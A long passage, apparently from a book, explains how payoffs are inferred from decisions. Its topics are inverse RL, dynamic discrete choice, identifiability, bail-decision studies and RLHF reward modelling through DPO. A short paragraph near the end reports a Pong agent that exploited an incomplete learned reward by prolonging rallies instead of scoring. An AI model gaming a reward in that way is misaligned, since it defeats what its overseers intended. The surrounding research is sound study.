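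Suppose the bank has b = 1 and β = 4, and the analyst initially thinks that c is equally likely to be 9 or 49. A reviewer refuses a payment with a 5% chance of fraud. Someone with c = 49 would do this 99.8% of the time, and someone with c = 9 only 12% of the time, so the probability that c is 49 rises from 50% to 89%. A second such refusal raises it to 99%. Each plausible payoff ends up with a probability, so the bank can see how far to trust the estimate. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that the widest-margin method is a special case of this approach. It picks the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with few nonzero entries.

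This way of modelling noise has an odd consequence. Imagine three equally good routes from A to B. One separates from the others at the first junction, and the other two share a road before dividing. A driver who chooses at random between equally good turnings takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, although all three are equally good. To avoid this, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole routes:

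P(route) = exp(w·f) / Z(w),

where f lists the features of the route, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all possible routes. Routes with equal rewards now have equal probabilities. Many other distributions over routes would give the same average features. This one has the highest entropy, which means that it spreads the probability as evenly as the observed averages allow.

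Fitting the weights comes down to comparing two averages. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to w is

(average features of the observed routes) − (average features that the model predicts).

The program starts with a guess at the weights. It works backwards from the destination to find how likely the model is to take each turning, then forwards from the starting point to find how often the model would use each road. If the model makes more left turns than the drivers do, the program lowers the weight on left turns and runs both passes again. It repeats this until the model's averages match the drivers'.

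Suppose two routes differ only in their left turns, with three on one and one on the other. Drivers take the three-turn route 20% of the time, so they make 1.4 left turns on average. With a weight of 0, the model predicts an even split and an average of 2 turns, so the slope is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. Adding the slope to the weight gives −0.6, which lowers the predicted average to 1.46. Repeating this step brings the weight to −0.69, where each extra left turn halves a route's probability relative to the other's.

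Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS records of over 100,000 miles driven by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 features, fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the usable trips, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their starting points and destinations.

| Method | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
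| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noise at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the accuracy comes from knowing that drivers want to arrive quickly, which was clear without the data. Learning their other preferences raised the share of distance predicted correctly by about six percentage points and the share of trips predicted nearly correctly by about ten. A companion study, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also used the learned preferences to infer a driver's destination from the first part of the trip.

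The 2008 method was only approximate when actions have uncertain results. Ziebart and others corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, which *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described as the most popular formulation.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

John Rust, the co-author of the 2026 survey, solved a problem of this kind two decades before the taxi study. His *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. As a bus engine ages, it costs more to maintain and is more likely to break down. Replacing it avoids these problems but costs thousands of dollars. Rust wanted to know what costs would make Zurcher's decisions optimal.

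Zurcher supplied about ten years of monthly mileage and repair records, from which Rust used 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses. In the model, Zurcher decides each month whether to keep or replace each engine. Keeping an engine has a running cost that rises with the miles driven since the last replacement. This cost includes Zurcher's estimate of the goodwill the company loses when a bus breaks down, which does not appear in any accounts. Replacing the engine costs a fixed amount and resets the mileage to zero.

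Engines with the same mileage did not always get the same treatment. Rust assumed that Zurcher also saw things that were missing from the records, and represented these as random additions to the payoff of each action. For a convenient choice of their distribution, the probability of replacement at mileage x is

P(replace) = σ(Q(x, replace) − Q(x, keep)),

which has the same form as the equation for the bank. To estimate the costs, a program tries a pair of values for the replacement cost and the rise in running costs. It solves Zurcher's planning problem for that pair, calculates how probable his actual decisions would have been, and then tries a better pair.

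As with the bank, the estimates are in arbitrary units. For the newer buses, the estimated replacement cost was 11.7 units. The actual average in Zurcher's invoices was $9,499, so one unit was worth about $810. Using this scale, Rust concluded that Zurcher expected monthly running costs to rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the engine (the figures in his table imply about $3.91). At $3.75, a bus with 300,000 miles on its engine would cost $225 a month more to run than one with a new engine.

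These figures could explain why Zurcher replaced engines in the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier, on average, than in a group of buses from 1975, even though each replacement cost about a quarter more. The model's estimate for the 1975 buses was only $1.70 per 5,000 miles, so Zurcher apparently believed that the newer ones became expensive to run more than twice as fast. Rust had no maintenance bills or breakdown records to check this against, but he could consult Zurcher. Some versions of the model fitted the records about equally well but gave different predictions for very old engines, for which there were few observations. Rust showed Zurcher the curves and asked which best represented his behaviour. Zurcher picked those in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles, and Rust kept the versions that produced them.

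Rust also reported that the data clearly rejected a model in which Zurcher cared only about the current month's costs, but the test behind this claim had a p-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for rejection. Ferrall (2021) pointed this out in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* and, after reprocessing the raw data, found two types of error in the original analysis.

Rust wanted to predict decisions in situations that had not arisen, so he calculated how many engines Zurcher would replace each year at different prices. A regression of past replacements on past prices could not have predicted this, because prices had hardly changed. The short-sighted and forward-looking models predicted the same number of replacements at the actual parts cost of $4,343, but the short-sighted one predicted more at low prices and fewer at high ones. So even a model that fits past decisions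 well can mispredict decisions at a new price if it misrepresents how the person thinks about the future.

Economists call Rust's approach dynamic discrete choice. His bus problem became its standard test case, and *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) used an enlarged version to test a new algorithm. Rawat and Rust show that, under Rust's assumption about the random additions, dynamic discrete choice has nearly the same mathematics as maximum causal entropy. The two fields explain the noise differently. Economists assume that Zurcher always made the best choice given things that only he could see, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually attribute the randomness to the person's errors or taste for variety.

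This matters to a bank that wants to replace its reviewer with a machine that applies the learned payoffs without the noise. The machine will do better than the reviewer if the reviewer sometimes approves payments above the cutoff by mistake, but worse if the reviewer approves them because of something the customer said on the telephone. The bank cannot tell from the log which is the case, because the same decisions are recorded either way.

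### Larger applications

The early methods needed a short list of features chosen by hand and a problem small enough to solve repeatedly. Later researchers replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can learn its own features, and estimated the model's average behaviour from a sample of simulated journeys. Some later methods improve the policy only slightly between changes to the reward, since finding the best policy each time would take too long.

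The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Their reward function had 360 million parameters, compared with 22 features in the taxi study. They reported a 16–24% improvement in the overall quality of the recommended routes. Routes suit the method unusually well because the map lists every option and each road always leads to the same place.

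Other decisions give the analyst less information. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the example of health economists who observe physicians' treatment decisions and want to quantify how the physicians weigh risk against benefit. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serialized fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. The state included the chapters' text, so a neural network had to learn which writing readers value. The researchers assumed that abandoning the story has a payoff of zero, which fixed the zero point of the scale. They then used the learned payoffs to simulate different prices and found that a publisher would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

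### What carries over to new circumstances

The main practical argument for learning payoffs instead of copying decisions is that payoffs should still apply when circumstances change, such as when a new security check lowers the rate of fraud. Some evidence supports this.

In the clearest demonstration, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) trained a simulated four-legged robot from an expert's behaviour and then disabled two of its legs. With one method, which trained the robot until a classifier could no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's, the damaged robot failed completely because what it had learned depended on having four working legs. Their own method separated the reward for being in a place from the effects of how the body moves. When they trained the damaged robot on the separated reward, it found a new way to crawl. The separation is guaranteed to work only if the result of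 each action is certain and the reward depends on the state alone. Rawat and Rust say the second condition is rarely met in economics, where the action itself usually has a cost.

Field experiments provide better evidence about people. An economist can estimate payoffs from a control group, predict how people would respond to a new policy, and compare the prediction with the behavior of a treatment group that experienced the policy. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which such predictions were accurate, Todd and Wolpin (2006) and the study of serialized fiction. They also cite Zhuang and colleagues (2024), who found that rewards learned from human drivers could guide a self-driving system in situations not covered in its training. These successes show that transfer is possible, but we can't estimate how often it fails from them because a survey's examples of success are not a representative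 sample.

Some failures are likely, partly because different payoffs can fit the same decisions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) warns that assuming the wrong form for the payoffs, such as a weighted sum when the true form is more complicated, can bias the estimates and any predictions made from them. Rawat and Rust conclude that a model with wrongly identified payoffs may do no better in a new environment than one that only copies observed decisions.

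A machine with correct payoffs also needs an accurate model of how the new environment works, and old decisions may contain little information about that. For example, a bank may learn from its staff's decisions that approving a fraudulent payment is 49 times as bad as approving an honest one is good. If its fraud detector is out of date, it will still refuse the wrong payments.

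## Why decisions alone do not reveal payoffs

A bank can infer payoffs that fit its staff's recorded decisions, but other payoffs may fit them just as well. Collecting more decisions of the same kind doesn't help, because all of these payoffs predict the new decisions equally well. Economists call this a failure of identification. It can happen because different payoffs lead to the same choices, or because staff with ordinary payoffs hold wrong beliefs or reason badly, and so make choices that unusual payoffs would also explain.

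### Different payoffs, same choices

An analyst who allows for noise can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because people with nothing at stake would choose at random, and the bank's staff do not. The scale of the payoffs remains unknown, but it doesn't affect which action is best.

A harder ambiguity remains. Ng and others showed in 1999 that one can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and change the reward to

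r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

without changing which policies are best. Computer scientists call this potential shaping. In each state, the person receives Φ for that state and pays the discounted average Φ of the next one. On arriving there, they get back on average what they have just paid. Over the whole future everything cancels except Φ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

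Suppose that approving an honest payment earns 1, approving a fraudulent one loses 49, and every refusal annoys the customer for the following month. Let γ be 0.8 per month. The staff refuse a payment when p, its chance of being fraudulent, is above 10%. One explanation is that an annoyed customer brings in 5 less that month, which the staff discount to 4. Another is that annoyed customers spend as much as before, but the staff dislike refusing people and count each refusal as a loss of 4. Setting Φ to 5 when the customer is annoyed and 0 otherwise turns the first reward into the second. Under both, refusing is worth −4 and approving is worth 1 − 50p, so the cutoff is 10%.

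Now the bank starts sending refused customers an apology that keeps them happy. If the staff chose their 10% threshold because they worried about losing business, they should lower it to 2%, because refusals no longer drive customers away. If they chose it because they dislike refusing, they should keep it at 10%. A machine that had learned the wrong one of these two rewards would have matched every past decision, but it would now mishandle every payment with a fraud probability between 2% and 10%.

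In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out how large this ambiguity is for people who choose with a known amount of noise. The analyst can pick any long-run value for each state, and exactly one reward will produce both those values and the observed choices. With n states and k actions, there are nk payoffs to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few to determine the payoffs. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to more general sets of states and adds that choices also don't constrain the payoffs of events that never occur.

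Whether this matters depends on what the bank wants to do. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes that data are good enough for a task if every reward that fits them gives the same result. The same actions are optimal under all the shaped rewards as long as the consequences of those actions stay the same. A bank that only wants to repeat its staff's policy in unchanged conditions can therefore use any of these rewards.

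There may be no guarantee that payoffs fitted to past decisions still hold once conditions change. Suppose half of refused customers leave the bank. A payoff of −10 for each who leaves and 0 for each who stays averages −5, as does a payoff of 0 for each who leaves and −10 for each who stays. If better service cuts the share who leave to 10%, the first payoff averages −1 and the second −9. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward that fits the old data perfectly can take any value for actions whose consequences have changed. This result requires payoffs that depend on what happens after the action, as they do here.

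Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by assuming the payoff of one action, as we did when we set the payoff of refusing to 0. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents the proof that this is enough to recover the other payoffs. The choice probabilities give the difference in long-run value between each action and the one whose payoff is assumed. The assumed payoff then determines the long-run value of every state. Subtracting the discounted future value from an action's long-run value gives its immediate payoff.

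Kang calls this a normalization because, for any behaviour the model allows, some reward of this form still fits. But the assumption can determine the prediction. In the apology example, an analyst who assumes that refusing always earns 0 will conclude that approving is worth an extra 4 whatever the customer's mood, and will predict that the cutoff stays at 10%. That prediction is wrong if the staff were worried about lost business.

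Recent work often aims to recover less than the true reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to select one of the compatible rewards, which makes clear which reward the method is estimating. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers players who respond to one another and seeks a reward that gives approximately the same best responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible when the analyst has seen only one pair of strategies.

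### Wrong beliefs that look like payoffs

When the bank calculated c/b = 49 from a 2% cutoff, it assumed that the staff knew the true probabilities. Suppose the staff refuse every payment with a true fraud probability above 2%, but believe that a payment at this cutoff has a 4% chance of being fraudulent, perhaps because they remember the frauds they missed. Then b/(b + c) = 0.04, so c/b = 0.96/0.04 = 24, which means they consider a missed fraud only about half as bad as the bank inferred.

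A machine that combined the ratio of 49 with accurate probabilities would repeat the staff's mistake. It would refuse every payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud, although by the staff's own payoffs it should refuse only those above 4%. A payment with a 3% chance of fraud is worth 0.97 − 0.72 = 0.25 to the staff, but the machine would refuse it.

The bank cannot find this out from the log. Any positive ratio k fits, because staff with that ratio would behave exactly the same way if they believed the probability at the cutoff was 1/(1 + k). A similar difficulty arises in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026), which studies people who decide how much information to gather before choosing. The paper gives conditions under which an analyst who has fixed some reference values can determine people's payoffs from their choices. It could not show this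 without restricting what people believed beforehand.

The same confusion affects research on discrimination. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) estimated that discrimination by New York City judges accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap in pretrial release rates between white and Black defendants. They note that racial bias can come from preferences or from inaccurate stereotypes, and they designed their measure to capture discrimination whatever its source. The source matters when automating the decision, because accurate predictions would correct a false stereotype but leave a prejudiced payoff function unchanged.

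### Mistakes that look like payoffs

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard model of noisy choice can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being taken. A good fit to the data is therefore weak evidence that people choose as the model assumes. If they choose differently, the reward inferred from their decisions may not be their own.

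Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an analyst could learn without assuming anything about how people choose. They described a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The analyst sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward then fits any behaviour, because some planner would always produce that behaviour from that reward.

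The three standard examples can be applied to the bank's reviewer. The reviewer may have no preferences and decide purely from habit. The reviewer may want only to make exactly these decisions, and succeed perfectly. Or the reviewer may want above all to avoid making exactly these decisions, and always do the worst thing possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that it doesn't help to prefer the simplest explanation, as people usually do when many theories fit the evidence. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. A program that describes the reviewer's planner and reward becomes a program for the reviewer's behaviour once we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. So no pair that produces this behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three absurd pairs each consist of a program for the behaviour plus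 a few lines, so they are about as simple as a pair can be.

The pair that we would consider correct is probably more complicated, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann presented this part of the argument as a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational, between cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds.

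Even choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't tell us whether they want a thing or its opposite. If we reverse the reward and have the planner minimize it instead of maximizing it, the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly longer. In the researchers' example, Alice holds a poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he holds them. In practice we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that test assumes that she uses what she knows to get what she wants.

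A commentary on LessWrong notes that the proof is specific to simplicity measured by program length and does not clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning, although its author suspected that these would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann considered adding running time to the measure, but the explanation from pure habit would still be among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but not combinations of them.

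A more practical reply is that the model of human choice doesn't have to be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports simulations with various biases in which small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward when certain conditions on the model were likely to hold. This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because an analyst who starts with a roughly correct model has already made the kind of assumption they said was necessary.

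Armstrong and Mindermann used the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions, but people seem to share many of them. *Normative assumptions*, a follow-up post, observes that almost everyone regards being influenced by an irrelevant number as a bias rather than a value. Another post, *"Normative assumptions" need not be complex*, argues that the assumptions can be much simpler than the reward they help to recover. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried a version of this approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann thought promising. They describe its model of the planner as starting out noisily rational and then adapting to fit a person's systematic errors.

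Weak assumptions are enough to rule out absurd explanations of the bank reviewer's decisions, such as that the reviewer is trying to lose money. Other patterns are harder to interpret. Suppose the reviewer refuses more payments on the day after missing a fraud. This could be an overreaction, which a machine should correct. Or the reviewer may think that two losses in two days would damage the bank's reputation more than two losses a month apart, in which case the machine should copy the pattern. The log is consistent with both explanations, so somebody has to decide which to assume.

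### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant will await trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the judge predicts the defendant would do if released. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction and asked whether it would choose better than the judges.

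The records show whether released defendants committed crimes, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can badly mislead an algorithm. For example, if judges jail young men who behave threateningly in court and release the calm ones, an algorithm trained on released defendants will underestimate the risk that young men pose.

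Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. From the lenient judge's 90, the algorithm can jail the 10 it rates most dangerous. We know from the records what each of the remaining 80 did, because the lenient judge released them all. If they committed fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has done better at the same jailing rate, without any guesses about missing outcomes.

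"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" simulated using an algorithm to make bail decisions, and found that it could cut crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or jail 42.0% fewer people without more crime. A national dataset gave similar results. The paper also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions, and concluded that judges seem to treat noise as if it were informative.

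A judge may have aims that the algorithm ignores, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be a good one by the judge's own payoffs. Kleinberg and colleagues checked the two aims that worried them most, preventing violent crime and avoiding racial inequity. They found that the algorithm's decisions would reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and jail a significantly lower percentage of African Americans and Hispanics. These results make it hard to explain the whole gap between judges and the algorithm by a special concern about either aim, but they don't exclude unmeasured aims, such as keeping a parent at home with young children.

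### When a choice proves a mistake

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) sets out what an analyst must assume to call a decision a mistake. It shows that no pattern of release decisions can prove that a judge made a mistake if the judge's payoffs may depend on everything about a defendant, or if the analyst assumes nothing about what jailed defendants would have done if released. An odd decision could then always reflect an unusual payoff or something the judge learned in court.

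The test therefore needs two more kinds of information. The analyst has to name some characteristics that affect the judge's predictions but not the judge's payoffs. Rambachan, for example, let judges' payoffs depend on a defendant's race but assumed that a record of earlier pretrial misconduct affects only their predictions of risk. The analyst also needs limits on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which the random assignment of cases to judges can provide.

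Suppose that 18 of the 90 defendants released by the lenient judge above fail to appear in court. Between 0 and 10 of the 10 in jail would also fail to appear if released, so between 18 and 28 of every 100 defendants would fail to appear if everyone were released. If 15 of the strict judge's 80 released defendants fail to appear, then between 3 and 13 of the 20 in jail would have failed to appear if released, or 15% to 65% of them.

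An analyst can calculate such limits for smaller groups and look for defendants whom the judge has ranked in the wrong order. Suppose that jailed defendants with clean records would have failed to appear at most 30% of the time, while released defendants of the same race with poor records failed to appear 40% of the time. A judge with accurate beliefs and one cutoff for that race would release only people below the cutoff and jail only people above it, so no released group could fail to appear more often than a jailed one. This holds whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, because accurate beliefs would already account for it.

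Rambachan applied the test to individual New York City judges from 2008 to 2013. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting who would fail to appear, and Rambachan (2024), the published version, gives the same figure for misconduct risk. These judges reacted too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. The other judges may have made mistakes that the test could not detect. The estimate also depends on the assumption about payoffs. A judge who thinks that defendants with poor records suffer more in jail, and releases them for that reason, would fail the test without making any prediction mistakes.

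Rambachan notes that the bail study can support conclusions about judges' decision-making only if payoffs are the same for all defendants and all judges, and if private information does not vary between judges. His own approach is more cautious than comparing an algorithm with all judges together, because his test allows payoffs and information to differ freely between judges.

His results also favour automating only some decisions. He measured welfare by a weighted average of the jailing rate and the rate at which released defendants fail to appear, and took the worst case that the missing outcomes allow. Among judges who failed the test, automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as the judges and up to 20% better. Automating all their decisions did up to 25% worse under some weights, possibly because judges know useful things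 that aren't in the records about defendants in the middle of the risk range.

### What further evidence can settle

Observing the same people in different circumstances helps distinguish rewards that differ by potential shaping. The bank could compare its staff's cutoff before and after it introduces the apology. A fall to 2% would show that they had been worried about lost business. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them or the people discount the future differently. Staff with γ = 0.4 would have a cutoff of 6% if they cared about lost business and 10% if they disliked refusing.

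The payoffs must be the same in both environments, and if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated payoffs. Adding more environments does not necessarily separate payoffs from irrationality, because an unrestricted planner can fit any behaviour in any number of them. Repeated choices can help with a more limited kind of irrationality. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows that when people cannot distinguish between similar options, an analyst can generally use data from several occasions to work out how they choose among those options.

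To separate beliefs from payoffs, the bank could ask reviewers to record a fraud probability with each decision. If they record 4% at the cutoff, their ratio is 24. This works only if they report what they believe and act on it. The bank could also show them the detector's probability, but this experiment is harder to interpret than it looks.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examined a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. They argue that a judge who wants to be consistent may ignore a score that appears in only some cases, but rely on it if it appears in all of them. The effect measured in the trial could then differ from the effect the score would have if the court adopted it. A bank that showed probabilities for only half of its payments would have the same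 problem.

Random assignment of cases limits what the missing outcomes could be, but it provides no direct information about payoffs. A bank can obtain the missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the payments it would normally refuse. With c/b = 49, each payment with a 5% chance of fraud costs the bank, on average, 1.5 times what it earns on an honest payment, so a sample of 1,000 would cost 1,500 times those earnings. A court could hardly release dangerous defendants for the same purpose.

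Direct questions can leave out probabilities. The bank could ask its staff whether they would rather miss one fraud or lose 30 honest payments. Someone with a ratio of 24 would rather miss the fraud, and someone with a ratio of 49 would rather lose the payments, regardless of how common they think fraud is.

Skalse and colleagues proved that comparisons can also remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, if people compare short pieces of behaviour as well as whole histories. Some inconsistency in the answers is useful, because the share of people who prefer one option shows how much better it is, while perfectly consistent answers give only a ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data and noise of exactly the right form. What people say they value can also change with the order of the questions, according to evidence cited by Armstrong and Mindermann.

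## Learning payoffs from human ratings and comparisons

A bank's staff can compare a missed fraud with lost payments because both are easy to describe. The qualities that make one summary of a report better than another are much harder to describe, though many people who could not write a good summary can recognize one. Developers of language models therefore show people two outputs and ask which is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which tends to give higher scores to the outputs people prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. Computer scientists call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

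### From comparisons to scores

The usual assumption about how scores relate to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the same function as in the formula for the bank's reviewer. Equal scores mean 50%, a one-point gap means 73% and a two-point gap 88%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

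Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, as the bank's analyst did. Each comparison adds a loss of

−log σ(r_w − r_l),

where w is the answer the person preferred and l is the other one. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model had put the preferred answer one point ahead, and 1.31 if it had put it one point behind. If 73 out of 100 people prefer A to B, the average loss is lowest when A is one point ahead. With a bigger gap, the extra loss on the 27 votes for B outweighs the saving on the 73 votes for A.

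People could score each output instead of comparing outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons because people made them more consistently than they gave scores. In simulated robotics, they also found that a reward model learned much better from comparisons than from exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in size. In video games, neither was consistently better.

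Comparisons can also supply the weights that a written rubric doesn't specify. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) studies plans for repairing harm that a computer-using agent has caused. A language model that judges such plans from a rubric has to guess how much each criterion should count. If people compare plans using the same rubric, a reward model can learn the weights from their choices.

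### Backflips and instructions

Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of experience, more than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues had people compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They trained a reward model on the answers and, at the same time, used its scores to train an agent. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The researchers trained several reward models at once and asked people about the pairs for which the models' predictions differed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

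On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent did well on some of them but never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which it isn't clear how anyone would write a reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

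In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained only to continue text. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, then used it to train the language model on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

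The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

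Most of these preferences came from the pool of people who had supplied the training data, so the test partly measured how well the model had learned their tastes. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much, but they came from the same recruitment firms. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not with human values in general.

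The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by contractors left out of its training. Two contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The reward model may still have had more to learn, because a model can predict contractors' choices more often than two contractors agree. For example, if for every pair of answers 84% of contractors would choose the same one, two contractors would agree only 73% of the time, but a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

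### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is most reliable on answers like the ones people compared, which mostly came from the language model before this stage of training. Developers therefore penalize the policy π for moving away from its starting point, π_ref. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a question, y is the policy's answer and β sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the answers that the policy now gives. It is zero if nothing has changed.

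Suppose a question has two possible answers. A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, and the starting model gives A 10% of the time. With β = 1, the options include these:

| How often the model gives A | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The best share for A is 45%. In general, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Halving β would raise A's share to 86%.

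The penalty also stops the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. InstructGPT still got worse on some standard language tests despite the penalty, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced those losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

### Doing without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the formula for the best policy also works backwards. Given a policy, one can calculate the reward for which it would be the best:

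r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum used for rescaling. It is impractical to compute, because it covers every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a question and so cancels when we compare two of them. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

This loss contains only the policy and its starting point, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. The learned payoffs are stored in how far the policy has moved from that starting point. In the example above, raising the probability of A from 10% to 45% multiplies it by 4.5 and multiplies the probability of B by 0.61. The logarithms of these two numbers differ by 2, which is the difference in reward.

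Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It matched or beat the standard procedure on summaries and short dialogues, and it was much simpler to run. The method's weakness is that the comparisons are usually fixed in advance. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, instead uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the reward applies to the answers the model is currently writing.

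When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and nobody was comparing clips of the agent's new behavior.

### Letting a model make the comparisons

Human comparisons are slow to collect, and developers need new ones whenever they change what they want. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a language model make some of them, guided by a constitution of about ten principles. For those comparisons, people exercise their judgment earlier, when they write the principles.

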